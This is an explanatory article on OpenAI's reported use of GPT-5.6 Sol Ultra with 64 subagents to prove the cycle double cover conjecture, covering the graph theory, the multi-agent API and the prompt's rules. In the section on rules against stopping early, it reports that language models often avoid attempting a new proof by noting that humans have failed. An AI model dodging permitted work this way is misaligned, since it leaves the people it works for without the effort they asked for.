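# How GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Used 64 Parallel Subagents to Prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture

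## The conjecture, the announcement and what OpenAI published

The cycle double cover conjecture belongs to graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. The claim is that in any network where no single line is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a list of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. Mathematicians tried to prove it for at least fifty years. On 10 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had found a proof in just under an hour, with 64 copies of the model working in parallel. The mathematician Carmesin has since confirmed in *The cycle double cover theorem* that the proof is correct.

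### Graphs, bridges and double covers

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines that join them, called edges. Two vertices may have more than one edge between them (parallel edges). A cycle is a closed loop that visits no vertex twice. In *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, an exposition for advanced undergraduates, Oum (2026) formally defines a cycle as a connected piece of the graph in which exactly two edges meet at every vertex. Two parallel edges make a cycle of length two, but a single edge walked there and back does not count. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles, repeats allowed, that together use every edge exactly twice.

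The simplest example is a triangle, which has three edges and only one cycle, the triangle itself. Listing that cycle twice gives a double cover, because each edge is then used twice. Some larger graphs also need repeated cycles. Carmesin gives the example of the bowtie, two triangles that share one corner. Its only double cover uses each triangle twice. More often, the cycles are different and share edges. In the graph of a tetrahedron (four vertices, each joined to the other three), the four triangular faces form a double cover because every edge borders two faces. The three cycles that pass through all four vertices also form a double cover.

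A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. No cycle can contain a bridge, because the rest of the cycle would still connect the bridge's two ends after the bridge was removed. So no list of cycles can cover a bridge twice, and a graph with a bridge has no double cover. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a double cover.

Every edge of a bridgeless graph lies on some cycle, so it is easy to cover every edge at least once. Covering every edge exactly twice is harder, because a cycle chosen to fix the count in one part of the graph also passes through other parts and changes the count there.

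Part of the problem's appeal is geometric. Given a double cover, Carmesin glues a disc onto each cycle. Every edge then borders two discs, so the discs form a closed surface, possibly with a few points pinched together. The conjecture is therefore that every bridgeless graph fits on such a surface with discs for faces. A stronger version, the strong embedding conjecture, is that every graph that stays connected when any one vertex is removed fits this way on a surface without pinches. According to Oum, the stronger version is still open in general, though the new theorem settles it for cubic graphs, in which exactly three edge-ends meet at every vertex.

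### Who asked, and what they could prove

Nobody is sure who first posed the question. Oum credits George Szekeres (1973) with the version for bridgeless cubic graphs, Paul Seymour (1979) with the version for all bridgeless graphs, and Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh (1978) with an equivalent statement. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* also names W. T. Tutte, based on a private letter.

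*Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026), a note from September, reproduces the letter Tutte wrote on 22 July 1987 to the graph theorist Herbert Fleischner, who had asked where the conjecture came from. Tutte did not know, but he thought it had been "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". Zhang, who has written two books on the subject, concludes that the problem had been open for at least 80 years, not 50 as the press had reported.

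That figure is a little generous. Tutte didn't date those conversations, but he described his 1948 paper as the nearest he had come to the conjecture, and 1948 is 78 years before OpenAI's announcement. "About 80 years" seems fair for how long mathematicians had talked about the problem, though the conjecture wasn't published until 1973.

By 2026 they had settled several large classes of graph:

- **Planar graphs**, those that can be drawn on paper without crossings. François Jaeger observed that the boundaries of the faces do the job, as in the tetrahedron. (If the graph has a vertex whose removal disconnects it, one first cuts it into blocks at such vertices.)
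- **3-edge-colourable cubic graphs.** Suppose you can colour the edges red, blue and green so that all three colours meet at every vertex. The red and blue edges together then form separate cycles, since each vertex has one of each. The same goes for red and green, and for blue and green. Every edge belongs to two of the three pairs, so these cycles are a double cover. OpenAI credits the observation to Szekeres, but Tutte's letter says he had shown it in the 1948 paper.
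- **Bridgeless graphs with no Petersen subdivision.** The Petersen graph is a cubic graph on ten vertices that has no such colouring, and a subdivision of it is a copy with extra vertices placed along the edges. Brian Alspach, Luis Goddyn and Zhang proved this case in 1994.

Jaeger pointed out in 1985 that any smallest counterexample would have to be a snark, which is a bridgeless cubic graph whose edges cannot be 3-coloured. In 2000 Andreas Huck showed, with the help of computer searches, that it could contain no cycle shorter than twelve edges. But Martin Kochol had already built snarks whose shortest cycle is as long as one likes, so ruling out short cycles one length at a time could never finish the proof. Spencer, in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, mentions several other attempts that looked promising until someone found a gap.

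### Agents and inference-time compute

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. GPT-5.6 is a reasoning model, meaning that it can produce "a long internal chain of thought" before it answers, according to OpenAI's system card. It becomes an agent when software lets it act on a task over many steps. The model writes a request, such as one to run code, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task complete.

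All of this uses inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a task, as opposed to the computation its developer used to train it. Two obvious ways to use more are to let one copy of the model think for longer and to run several copies at once. OpenAI's release post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes a customer setting for each. The max setting gives the model more time to explore alternatives and revise its work. The ultra setting runs several agents in parallel, four by default, and uses more tokens to produce better and faster results. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a primary agent in ultra assigns tasks to subagents, which work in parallel, and then combines their output.

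"GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra" is GPT-5.6 Sol run at the ultra setting, not a separate model. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the smaller two are Terra and Luna.

### The announcement

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a limited preview. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that the company had staggered the rollout at the US government's request.

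The next day Ethan Knight, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that the model had proved the conjecture "using 64 subagents in just under one hour". He attached the proof and the prompt OpenAI had given the model. King of Computer Media's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (2026) reproduces nearly all of the post.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* dates the full public release to Friday, the day of Knight's post, and says OpenAI timed the proof to coincide with the release. OpenAI's release post is dated Thursday but allowed 24 hours for the rollout, so the two dates are consistent.

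OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that lets a computer verify every step. The exact release date is less clear. Knight's post offered only "the prompt and proof". *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026), a later mathematical paper, dates both the written proof and the Lean code to 9 July in its reference list, the day before the announcement, and Spencer writes that the two came out together. But King of Computer Media reported, in an article first posted on 14 July, that nobody had checked the proof in Lean; it had probably missed the code.

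The paper is three pages long and lists no human author. In a one-sentence statement on AI use, OpenAI writes that the proof is "entirely due to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra" and that the paper was written with Codex, the company's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

So Sol Ultra found the argument, and then Codex helped turn it into the paper that mathematicians read. Sol Ultra's own output at the end of its hour is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was already a clean three-page proof or something much longer and messier, or whether anyone at OpenAI edited the text along the way. The sentence also leaves out a visible human contribution, the two-page prompt. Whoever wrote it had clear views on how a search for a proof goes wrong.

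### What is public and what is not

The public record of the run consists of the paper, the Lean code, OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, which the company describes as the full prompt, and two figures from Knight's post, 64 subagents and a time of just under one hour.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released anything else about it, including a transcript, a log of which agent did what, the token count, the cost, or the number of attempts it made before getting a proof. Neither the paper nor the prompt gives the date of the run. The mathematicians who have since written about the result, including Oum, Carmesin and Zhang, discuss the proof or its history but add nothing about how the agents found it.

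Within a day, readers on the forum Hacker News were asking what the run had cost, how many earlier prompts had failed, and whether OpenAI had used proof-checking software to pick out the winning answer. In the same thread, mNovak remarked on how much of the prompt just urges the model to solve the problem. One reader found it ironic that OpenAI had published a polished proof and hidden the work that led to it, since mathematicians are often criticized for doing the same.

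Some cost figures circulated, but none came from OpenAI. King of Computer Media gives $275 to $485, or up to $13,000 on faster hardware, and attributes this to "industry estimates". The same numbers appear in that Hacker News thread, where a reader calculated them by assuming that all 64 subagents wrote without pause for a full hour. For the lower range, the reader used the speeds of an older model, GPT-5.5. The figures are only a guess, though a reasonable one for the order of magnitude.

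The missing number of attempts matters more than the missing cost. A proof found on the two-hundredth try is as valid as one found on the first, but it is much weaker evidence of the model's ability. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, was among the first to assess the proof in public. He wrote more generally that large AI companies are attacking many open problems at once "and only reporting the successes, of course", in remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

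The prompt's wording is weak evidence for the same thing. The prompt forbids the model to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", and "or benchmark" looks like a leftover from a template that OpenAI had used on other problems. The wording doesn't show how many other problems there were.

The prompt can't replace the missing log either, because it records only what OpenAI told the model to do. The model didn't follow it in at least one respect. OpenAI told it to spend at least eight hours before considering returning, but Knight's figure for the run is under one hour. The model may have followed the other instructions more closely, but we can't check without a transcript.

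OpenAI disclosed more a few weeks later, in August 2026, when it published solutions to ten more open problems, found by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, it also published Lean code, a cost of under $2,000 per problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, and a document in which the model reconstructed how the proofs were found, based on reasoning that OpenAI kept private. Willison noted that the company still did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without getting a solution.

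## What a subagent is, and what "64 concurrent agents" means

A subagent is another copy of the model that an agent starts and gives a task. Outsiders have no log of this run, so they don't know what its subagents did, but OpenAI has documented what subagents can do. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers who call GPT-5.6 from their own programs through the company's API (application programming interface). It doesn't cover Ultra, but OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the same feature as "also how the ultra capability setting in ChatGPT works".

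### The tree of agents

A run begins with a single root agent, named `/root`. It receives the user's task and decides whether to start subagents, how many to start and what each should do. The developer doesn't have to plan this in advance. The orchestration software, the program around the model, carries out whatever the root requests.

Agents are named like file paths. If the root starts an agent called `reviewer`, that agent's full name is `/root/reviewer`. Subagents can also start subagents, forming a tree with the root at the top. If the reviewer starts a `tester`, the tester's full name is `/root/reviewer/tester`.

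In the API, every agent in the tree runs the same model and has the same tools. The software adds a message to each agent's instructions describing all the agents as "equally intelligent and capable". A subagent differs from the root only in its task, its place in the tree and what it has read so far.

OpenAI hasn't listed the tools the agents had in this run. The prompt includes rules about web search and a request for "computational sanity checks", which suggests that the agents could search the web and run code.

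Each agent also has its own context, which is the text it works from: its instructions, the messages it has received, its earlier reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The software compresses each agent's context separately when it grows too long. Keeping contexts separate helps because, according to OpenAI's Codex documentation, a model tends to become less reliable as its context fills with marginal detail. The subagents can keep the messy intermediate work in their own contexts and send only a summary to the main agent.

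In mathematics, the messy work might be twenty pages of failed case analysis, which the root doesn't need to read if a subagent can report the one case that fails. But separate contexts mean a subagent can't see the other agents' findings unless they are passed to it, so two subagents can each spend half an hour on the same failed approach.

When a subagent finishes, the software delivers its answer to its parent, the agent that started it. The tester's result goes to the reviewer, which decides what to pass up to the root. Only the root gives the final answer to the user. A correct proof from deep in the tree could therefore fail to reach the user if a parent misjudged it.

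### The six actions

An agent manages other agents by requesting one of six actions, much as it would request to run code. OpenAI describes each action in one line, and *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a programmer's walkthrough of Codex's public source code, gives more detail on how the actions behave in Codex. In both sources, a "turn" is one stretch of an agent's work, which ends when the agent gives its answer or another agent interrupts it.

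- `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and gives it a first task. The parent also chooses how much of its own history to copy into the new agent's context: all of it, the last few turns, or none.
- `send_message` puts a message in an existing agent's mailbox but doesn't start a new turn. The root can use it to pass on a fact, such as a counterexample that another subagent has just found.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work and wakes it if it is idle. The subagent still has its earlier context, so the root can ask it to repair its own argument without explaining the problem again.
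- `wait_agent` pauses the agent that calls it until something new arrives in its mailbox.
- `interrupt_agent` stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context. The root can call a subagent off a hopeless approach and then give it a different one.
- `list_agents` returns the current tree, with each agent's status and the last task it received.

Subagents can use these actions too, but they can send the root only messages and results, not follow-up tasks.

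The choice of how much history to copy in `spawn_agent` matters for a search because a subagent that starts with the root's whole history also starts with the approach the root currently favours. In its prompt, OpenAI asks the root not to tell most agents which approach is favoured, and the obvious way to do this is to copy little or no history. The root's actual choice isn't public.

Even a developer who repeated the run through the API could not read the messages that agents send each other, because the API encrypts them. The API does show which agent started which, and which agent sent and received each message.

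### An invented example

The sequence below is a made-up example, not part of OpenAI's run, and it uses a far easier problem than the conjecture. Suppose a user asks for a proof that every cubic graph with a cycle through all of its vertices has a cycle double cover.

1. The root calls `spawn_agent` with the task name `colouring` and no copied history. The message asks for a proof that the edges of such a graph can take three colours, with all three meeting at every vertex. The software creates `/root/colouring` and returns that name to the root.
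2. The root calls `spawn_agent` again and creates `/root/covers`. This agent's task is to assume that the three-colouring exists and build a double cover from it. Both subagents are now working, and the root calls `wait_agent`.
3. `/root/colouring` answers first. Its lemma is to colour the edges of the long cycle red and blue in alternation, which leaves one edge at each vertex, and to colour all of those green. The answer arrives in the root's mailbox and ends the wait.
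4. The root notices a gap, because red and blue can alternate all the way round only if the cycle has an even number of edges. It sends this objection to `/root/colouring` with `followup_task`.
5. `/root/colouring` returns the missing step. If the graph has *n* vertices, it has 3*n* edge-ends. Every edge has two ends, so 3*n* is even, and therefore *n* is even. The long cycle has *n* edges, so the colours do alternate.
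6. `/root/covers` returns the old argument for three-colourable graphs, which takes the cycles that each pair of colours forms.
7. The root puts the two lemmas together, checks that the second assumes only what the first proves, and gives the result as its final answer.

The lemma comes back to the root as ordinary text. The software doesn't mark it as true, so the root has to check it or have another agent check it. The division of labour works here because `/root/covers` can use the colouring without the proof that it exists. Open research problems are seldom this easy to divide, and much of the work may be looking for a way to do it.

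### What the number 64 limits

In its prompt, OpenAI told the root that it had "up to 64 concurrent agents". In the API, developers set such a limit with the `max_concurrent_subagents` parameter, which OpenAI defines as the largest number of subagents that can be active at the same time across the whole tree. Subagents at every depth count towards the limit, but the root does not. Idle subagents that have finished their work don't count either, because the limit applies to active turns.

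The API sets no fixed limit on the total number of subagents in a run or on the depth of the tree. A ceiling of 64 at once therefore allows very different runs. If all 64 subagents were replaced every ten minutes, the run would use 384 in an hour. If the root produced only twenty ideas worth trying, it would start only twenty subagents. The tree could be flat, with all 64 directly below the root, or the root could start eight subagents that each start seven more, for the same total of 64.

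When Ethan Knight announced that the model used "64 subagents", he may have meant the total number of agents, the most running at once, or the limit. The prompt calls for repeated new rounds of work, which would push the total above 64 if each round used new agents. The root could instead have reused the old ones with `followup_task`.

It is unclear whether 64 includes the root, though the difference matters little. By default the API allows three active subagents, while the Ultra setting runs four agents. These are probably the same arrangement, with the root counted only in the second. Agents in the API are told that they have four places, "including you", and OpenAI's release post compares Ultra's four agents with a one-agent baseline, which can only be a root working alone. By that count, "64 concurrent agents" would be a root and 63 subagents, one fewer than Knight's figure. The release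 post also has results for 16 agents, and the series 4, 16, 64 looks like a count that includes the root. Perhaps Knight was speaking loosely, or perhaps the software allowed 64 subagents and a root.

In June 2026, Codex by default allowed six open agent threads (a thread is the running record of one agent's work) and one level of subagents below the root, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. OpenAI advised users to keep the single level unless they needed more, because with more levels, a broad instruction to delegate can be repeated at each one and use a lot of tokens.

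| Setting | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra, default | 4 | Agents in parallel, apparently with the root |
| API, default | 3 | Active subagents, without the root |
| Codex, default in June 2026 | 6 | Open agent threads |
| Prompt for the conjecture | Up to 64 | Concurrent agents, perhaps with the root |

So the run could use about sixteen times as many agents as Ultra uses by default. OpenAI recommends the default of three subagents for most API workloads, but the API sets no fixed upper bound, so other developers can request 64 too. As of November 2026, OpenAI describes the same default, limit and six actions for its newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models.

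Besides changing the number of agents, Ultra uses the highest reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it answers) and lets ChatGPT delegate work without being asked, according to OpenAI. At most other levels, the user has to request subagents explicitly. This difference mattered little in this run because the prompt explicitly asked for subagents.

### "Multiagent v2"

The prompt included the instruction to use "multiagent v2 aggressively and dynamically". The name "multiagent v2" doesn't appear in the API guide, and the label developers use to turn on the API feature ends in "v1". But Codex has a feature called `multi_agent_v2`.

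It replaced an earlier system with five actions, which OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex listed in April 2026: `spawn_agent`, `send_input`, `resume_agent`, `wait_agent` and `close_agent`. According to *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI*, an independent article from about the same time, the old subagents could report only to their parents and had no readable names. The second version gave every agent a path such as `/root/reviewer` and let any agent write to any other. The feature was still changing when the article came out. The article mentions an `assign_task` action, for example, which does roughly what `followup_task` does now.

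There is fairly strong evidence that the API and the second Codex version share a design. *Codex Source Dive (III)* describes the same six actions that OpenAI lists for the API and locates the code for most of them in a folder named `multi_agents_v2`. In July 2026, a Codex user reported in the forum thread *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* that the new `spawn_agent` took only three inputs: a task name, a message and the amount of history to copy. OpenAI's API example has the same three inputs.

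The same user found that Codex's model catalogue assigned GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra to the second version and Luna to the first. Sol and Terra supported Ultra and Luna did not, so the user suspected that Ultra depends on the second version, but called the connection "unconfirmed".

The run therefore likely used Codex's second multi-agent system or a related internal system. This is an inference from the name and the matching design, since the prompt never mentions Codex and the paper credits Codex only with the writing. OpenAI's researchers may also have had a version of the software with features or limits that the public one lacks.

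The identification affects what the number 64 means. Codex limits how many subagent threads are open at once, including idle ones, whereas the API limits only how many are active. If the run followed the Codex rule and the root left its finished subagents open, then 64 also capped the total, and Knight's "64 subagents" could be an exact count of every subagent in the run.

### Other ways to spend the same computation

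A tree of agents is one way to use a lot of inference-time compute on a problem. Another is to have a single agent think for longer, as in OpenAI's max setting. That agent's work is all in one context, so each step can build on every earlier one and nothing gets lost in a summary. But it can follow only one line of reasoning at a time, and an early wrong turn stays in its context and may influence later steps.

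OpenAI warns developers that subagents may help less when a task depends on a single ordered chain of reasoning. A finished proof is such a chain, but agents can search for one independently, with one trying induction while another tries colourings. The API guide lists exploring separate approaches to a problem in parallel among the suitable uses for subagents.

Another method, usually called best-of-*N* sampling, is to run many copies independently on the whole problem and pick the best answer. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, 64 attempts raise the chance of success to about 47% without any coordination, but if *p* is 0.01%, they raise it to only about 0.6%. Repetition helps little when almost every copy tries the same failing approach. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise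 the correct answer, and attempts can't share partial results, such as a lemma that one has proved and another needs.

A majority vote takes the most common answer, which avoids having to pick the best one. It works for questions with short answers, such as a number, because right answers agree while wrong ones tend to differ from each other. It is close to useless for proofs, because 64 attempted proofs of the cycle double cover conjecture would all end with the same conclusion, whether or not their steps were valid.

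Unlike these methods, a root with subagents can assign different tasks, reassign subagents when too many are trying the same idea, pass a lemma from one to another, and ask one to repair an argument. But the software doesn't require any of this. A root that gives all 64 subagents the same task, waits, and returns the best result is doing best-of-64 sampling with extra overhead. OpenAI prompted the root to do much more than that, but the proof is only three pages long, and it's quite possible that one subagent found nearly all of it alone.

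## How the prompt told the model to divide the search

OpenAI's two-page prompt gave the root agent rules for dividing the work among its 64 agents and keeping them working. Without a log, outsiders can't tell which agent pursued which route or how many of the rules the root agent followed. Most of the rules guard against recognisable ways a search can fail, and researchers have seen several of these failures in other systems.

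### Spreading the agents over different ideas

OpenAI gave the root heuristics for dividing the agents among strategies and let it choose the numbers as it went. It told the root not to fix those numbers in advance. A fixed plan commits the agents before anyone knows which strategies are promising. If the root put eight agents on each of eight strategies and five of the strategies stalled within ten minutes, 40 agents would be stuck.

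OpenAI's prompt told the root agent to begin with "a genuinely diverse portfolio of approaches" and listed eleven kinds. Eight are useful throughout mathematics: restating the problem, reducing it to a different one, breaking the graph into simpler pieces, using induction on its structure, looking for invariants (properties that survive when the graph changes), taking an algebraic view, testing ideas by computer, and making extremal arguments (supposing the conjecture is false and studying the smallest counterexample). The other three have a history in research on double covers, so whoever wrote the list either knew the field or had help from a person or model that did. A flow formulation replaces the cycles with edge labels that balance at every vertex, a transition system records how cycles pass through each vertex, and an embedding is a drawing of the graph on a surface.

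The finished proof fits under two of these headings, algebra and flows. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026), a later exposition, reduces the proof to showing that a system of linear equations has a solution, and the equations use edge labels of the kind found in flows. The list revealed little about the proof, though, because graph theorists had been applying flows to this problem for decades.

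OpenAI also told the root not to reveal the currently favoured approach to most agents, so that early rounds would stay independent and the agents wouldn't all settle on "the same attractive but incomplete reduction". Starting subagents with little or none of the root's history would help with this, but that history presumably includes the prompt. A subagent that starts with none of it would know the rules on web search and partial progress only if the root repeated them in the subagent's task.

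The root was to maintain "an explicit registry of approach families", grouping agents by mathematical idea, regardless of wording. If many agents ended up in one family, the root was to move some of them to neglected formulations.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) draws the same distinction, between approach-level and surface-level diversity. Under its definition, two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their point of view (coordinate or classical geometry, for example). One agent might report "a parity argument" and another "a linear system over F_2" when both are doing the same calculation. If the root sorted these reports by wording, it would count two families and overestimate the breadth of its search. The root has to sort approaches using short reports on unfinished work, so it may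 well misclassify some.

### Lemmas as hard as the conjecture

A reduction shows that the conjecture would follow from some other statement, which often looks smaller. For example, Jaeger observed that any smallest counterexample must be a snark, so it would be enough to prove that every snark has a double cover. An agent that rediscovered this could seem close to success by reporting that it had reduced the conjecture to one lemma about a special class of cubic graphs. But the lemma is as hard as the conjecture, and mathematicians had been stuck on it since 1985.

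OpenAI told the root not to consider a route that ended at such a lemma close to completion unless it came with a genuinely new proof of the lemma, and not to let any approach dominate merely because its reductions were elegant. When a route stalled at a "theorem-strength missing lemma", the root had to mark it as blocked and could assign more agents to it only if someone proposed a new mechanism, invariant or construction.

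*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) illustrates the waste this is meant to prevent. In that experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, and wrote its proofs for the proof checker Rocq. One problem received more than 82 subagents and another 91, but many of them attacked the same core difficulty without a fundamentally new approach. The paper suggests stopping early when several agents fail at the same bottleneck, which is close to OpenAI's rule.

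The rule could also have done harm. Thomas Bloom suspects that the step people missed was a small variation on an approach they would have tried and dropped. A strict root might have marked that approach as blocked and then rejected the variation because it didn't look "materially new".

As a safeguard, the prompt told the model to keep "several incompatible proof routes alive through multiple rounds". OpenAI didn't define "incompatible", but an example might be an induction that removes one edge at a time and an algebraic argument that treats the whole graph at once. Work on one is of little use to the other, so if the root agent kept only the more promising route and that route failed, it would have to start again. The agents were to exchange ideas between routes only after they had developed each one far enough to show its gaps.

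### What independence is worth

A simple calculation shows why so many of the rules are about keeping agents apart. Suppose that each attempt at the proof has a 2% chance of success. If 64 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%.

Now suppose that the agents converge on four lines of work, and that agents on the same line do identical work, so that they succeed or fail together. The run then contains only four real attempts, and the chance of success is

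1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 8%.

Both runs cost the same.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that no attempt helps another, and that somebody recognises a correct proof when it appears. In practice, one agent may prove a lemma that another needs, which raises the chance of success. Agents taking the same approach may also get different results, since one may finish a calculation that another gets wrong, so 8% is probably too pessimistic for that case.

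It's less obvious why copies of a model should be dependent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that repeated answers to one prompt are normally independent because the software draws each one separately. In data from five sessions with a small model, they found that the success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions.

But nobody knows the success rate for a particular problem in advance. An average of 2% could mean a 2% chance on every problem, or a 20% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the other nine. In the second case, 64 attempts would almost certainly solve the one problem and never solve the others, so the chance of solving a problem picked at random would be 10% instead of 73%. Bay and Yearick prove that when the rate varies like this, applying the formula for independent attempts to the average rate gives only an upper bound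 on the chance of success.

For a hard conjecture, much of the uncertainty is about which approach can work. Suppose there are eight approach families and only one can lead to a proof. The table compares three ways to use 64 agents, assuming an agent in the right family has either a 16% or a 1% chance of success.

| Use of the 64 agents | 16% chance in the right family | 1% chance in the right family |
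|---|---|---|
| Eight agents in each family | 75% | 8% |
| All in one family, picked at random | 12.5% | 6% |
| All in a favourite that is right half the time | 50% | 24% |

In the 16% column, spreading the agents evenly beats following even a very good hunch, because eight agents in the right family are usually enough. It also does slightly better than letting each agent pick a family at random (73%), because random choices sometimes bunch together. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) describes a method that uses a similar effect. It draws answers from a model so that together they cover the possibilities more evenly, while each one remains an ordinary sample.

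The opposite policy does better in the 1% column. If the proof is hard to complete even by the right route, and the root has good reason to favour one route, the root should concentrate its agents on that route. This may be why OpenAI asked the root to keep "most" agents uninformed, rather than all of them, and to keep reassigning agents as evidence came in. In the Hacker News thread about the proof, kypro guessed that models don't search this broadly by default because a narrower search finds a decent answer sooner for most problems.

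### How alike the attempts of one model are

Several studies support OpenAI's worry about convergence, although none tested GPT-5.6 Sol on open problems. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), drawing on work from 2024 and 2025, reports that parallel sampling soon solves the easy problems, after which each additional one often takes exponentially more computation.

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) tested a model that writes proofs in Lean. Going from 32 independent attempts per theorem to 64 solved no additional theorems. When the researchers gave the model different proof skeletons to follow, it kept solving additional theorems as the number of attempts grew. Adding irrelevant comments before the theorem made the results worse, which suggests that, at least for that model, variety helped only when it changed the mathematical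 approach.

Bay and Yearick looked at 256 answers from one small model to each of 500 competition problems. The typical problem had the equivalent of only about 13 distinct answers. This is weaker evidence that the attempts repeated each other than it looks, because many attempts should agree when a problem has one correct answer, and two attempts can reach the same answer by different methods.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four models' strategies with those in solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. All four models usually got the right answer, but each found fewer distinct valid strategies than people had posted. When run repeatedly on 20 of the problems, the models found more strategies, but fewer new ones each time, and they never matched the human total. They did find some valid strategies missing from the human solutions, mostly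 in combinatorics and probability. Graph theory is usually counted as part of combinatorics, so the cycle double cover conjecture may have suited the models relatively well.

If all 64 agents were copies of Sol, as OpenAI's documentation suggests, no prompt could spread them beyond the ideas that Sol was capable of having. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system that can combine different models, lists relying on a single model as one cause of failure, because the system then inherits all of that model's blind spots.

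Keeping subagents independent can also deprive them of useful hints. In the Putnam experiment, the main agent wrote several paragraphs of mathematical strategy for each subagent, and the researchers concluded that these hints mattered. OpenAI's root agent would have lost some of that benefit by not telling most subagents which approach it favoured.

### Rules against stopping early

The rest of the prompt is mostly about effort. OpenAI said that partial progress would not count, and listed what it had in mind:

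- proofs for special classes of graph
- covers that use some edges more or fewer than two times
- variants that limit the length of the cycles or prescribe some of them
- reductions to another unproved conjecture
- computer checks up to some fixed size of graph
- a possible counterexample without a complete proof that it has no double cover

Human researchers publish much of this. The theorem of Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang on graphs with no Petersen subdivision and Huck's result on short cycles would both have failed the prompt's test. Both are real advances, but an agent that could count such a result as success could easily stop there, before proving the full conjecture.

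The prompt also forbade the root to answer that the problem is open. The model's training data almost certainly described such a famous conjecture as open, so a ban on looking up its status would not have been enough. According to Scientific American, many mathematicians have found that language models try to avoid attempting a new proof by pointing out that humans have failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that most of the prompt is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort".

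Anthropic has written similar prompts. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a line from those it used to have Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

The agents could search the web only for "ordinary mathematical background or standard named theorems". They were not allowed to look for a solution to the conjecture, or to search just to find out whether it was open. This kept them from giving up early, and it makes a success easier to interpret, since a copied proof would be little evidence of the model's ability. It could also have kept the agents away from old attempts with hidden gaps.

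The boundary is vague, however. A paper that proves a special case of the conjecture is neither a solution nor quite ordinary background, so the agents have to decide whether they may read it. The limit is also only a request. OpenAI could have enforced it by blocking certain pages or switching off search, but it hasn't said whether it did.

The prompt for the conjecture has six separate sentences telling the root to keep going or not to return too soon, although *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends stating each instruction once. OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. According to the guide, developers who use pro mode, another setting for difficult tasks, also needn't ask the model to "think harder".

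Perhaps research mathematics differs from coding, or perhaps OpenAI wrote the rules for an older model and never trimmed them. A fair test would be to run the same problem many times with and without each rule, but OpenAI has published no such test.

The prompt gave conflicting instructions about what to do if the search failed. In one place, OpenAI told the root to report its strongest rigorously proved result and the exact remaining gap if no proof survived checking. A few lines later, it told the root to return only with a complete proof, never with a partial result. The prompt also demanded at least eight hours of work "before even thinking of returning or giving up", which suggests that the root could give up after that. Since the search succeeded, the root never had to choose between the conflicting instructions.

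### Eight hours demanded, under one hour used

The eight-hour rule was probably meant to set a minimum time before the model could give up. It would be strange for OpenAI to want 64 agents to keep working for seven more hours on a problem they had already solved. On this reading, the model was allowed to return a proof early, as it did after just under one hour, according to Ethan Knight. The literal wording, however, covers any return, including one with a finished proof, so by that reading the model broke the rule.

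The eight hours could also be counted across all the agents, in which case 64 agents working at once would use them up in seven and a half minutes. Nothing in the prompt suggests that OpenAI meant this, though the wording allows it.

It's also unclear whether the root knew how much time had passed. Readers in the Hacker News thread pointed out that an agent can run a command to get the time, and that the software around a model can add timestamps to its messages. An agent with neither would have to guess, but the instruction might still signal how much effort OpenAI expected.

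Scientific American called the eight-hour line firm encouragement and said it was perhaps the most important part of the prompt. That may be true, but this run is poor evidence for it. The model never came near the deadline, so the run doesn't show whether it would have kept searching for eight hours without a proof. The line could still have changed how the root planned its work from the start, but only a comparison with runs that lacked the line would show whether it did.

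### Assuming that a proof exists

The most questionable instruction is to assume "that a complete affirmative proof exists". OpenAI didn't know whether one existed. The Decoder observes that the assumption ruled out the model's most likely honest answer, that the conjecture was open.

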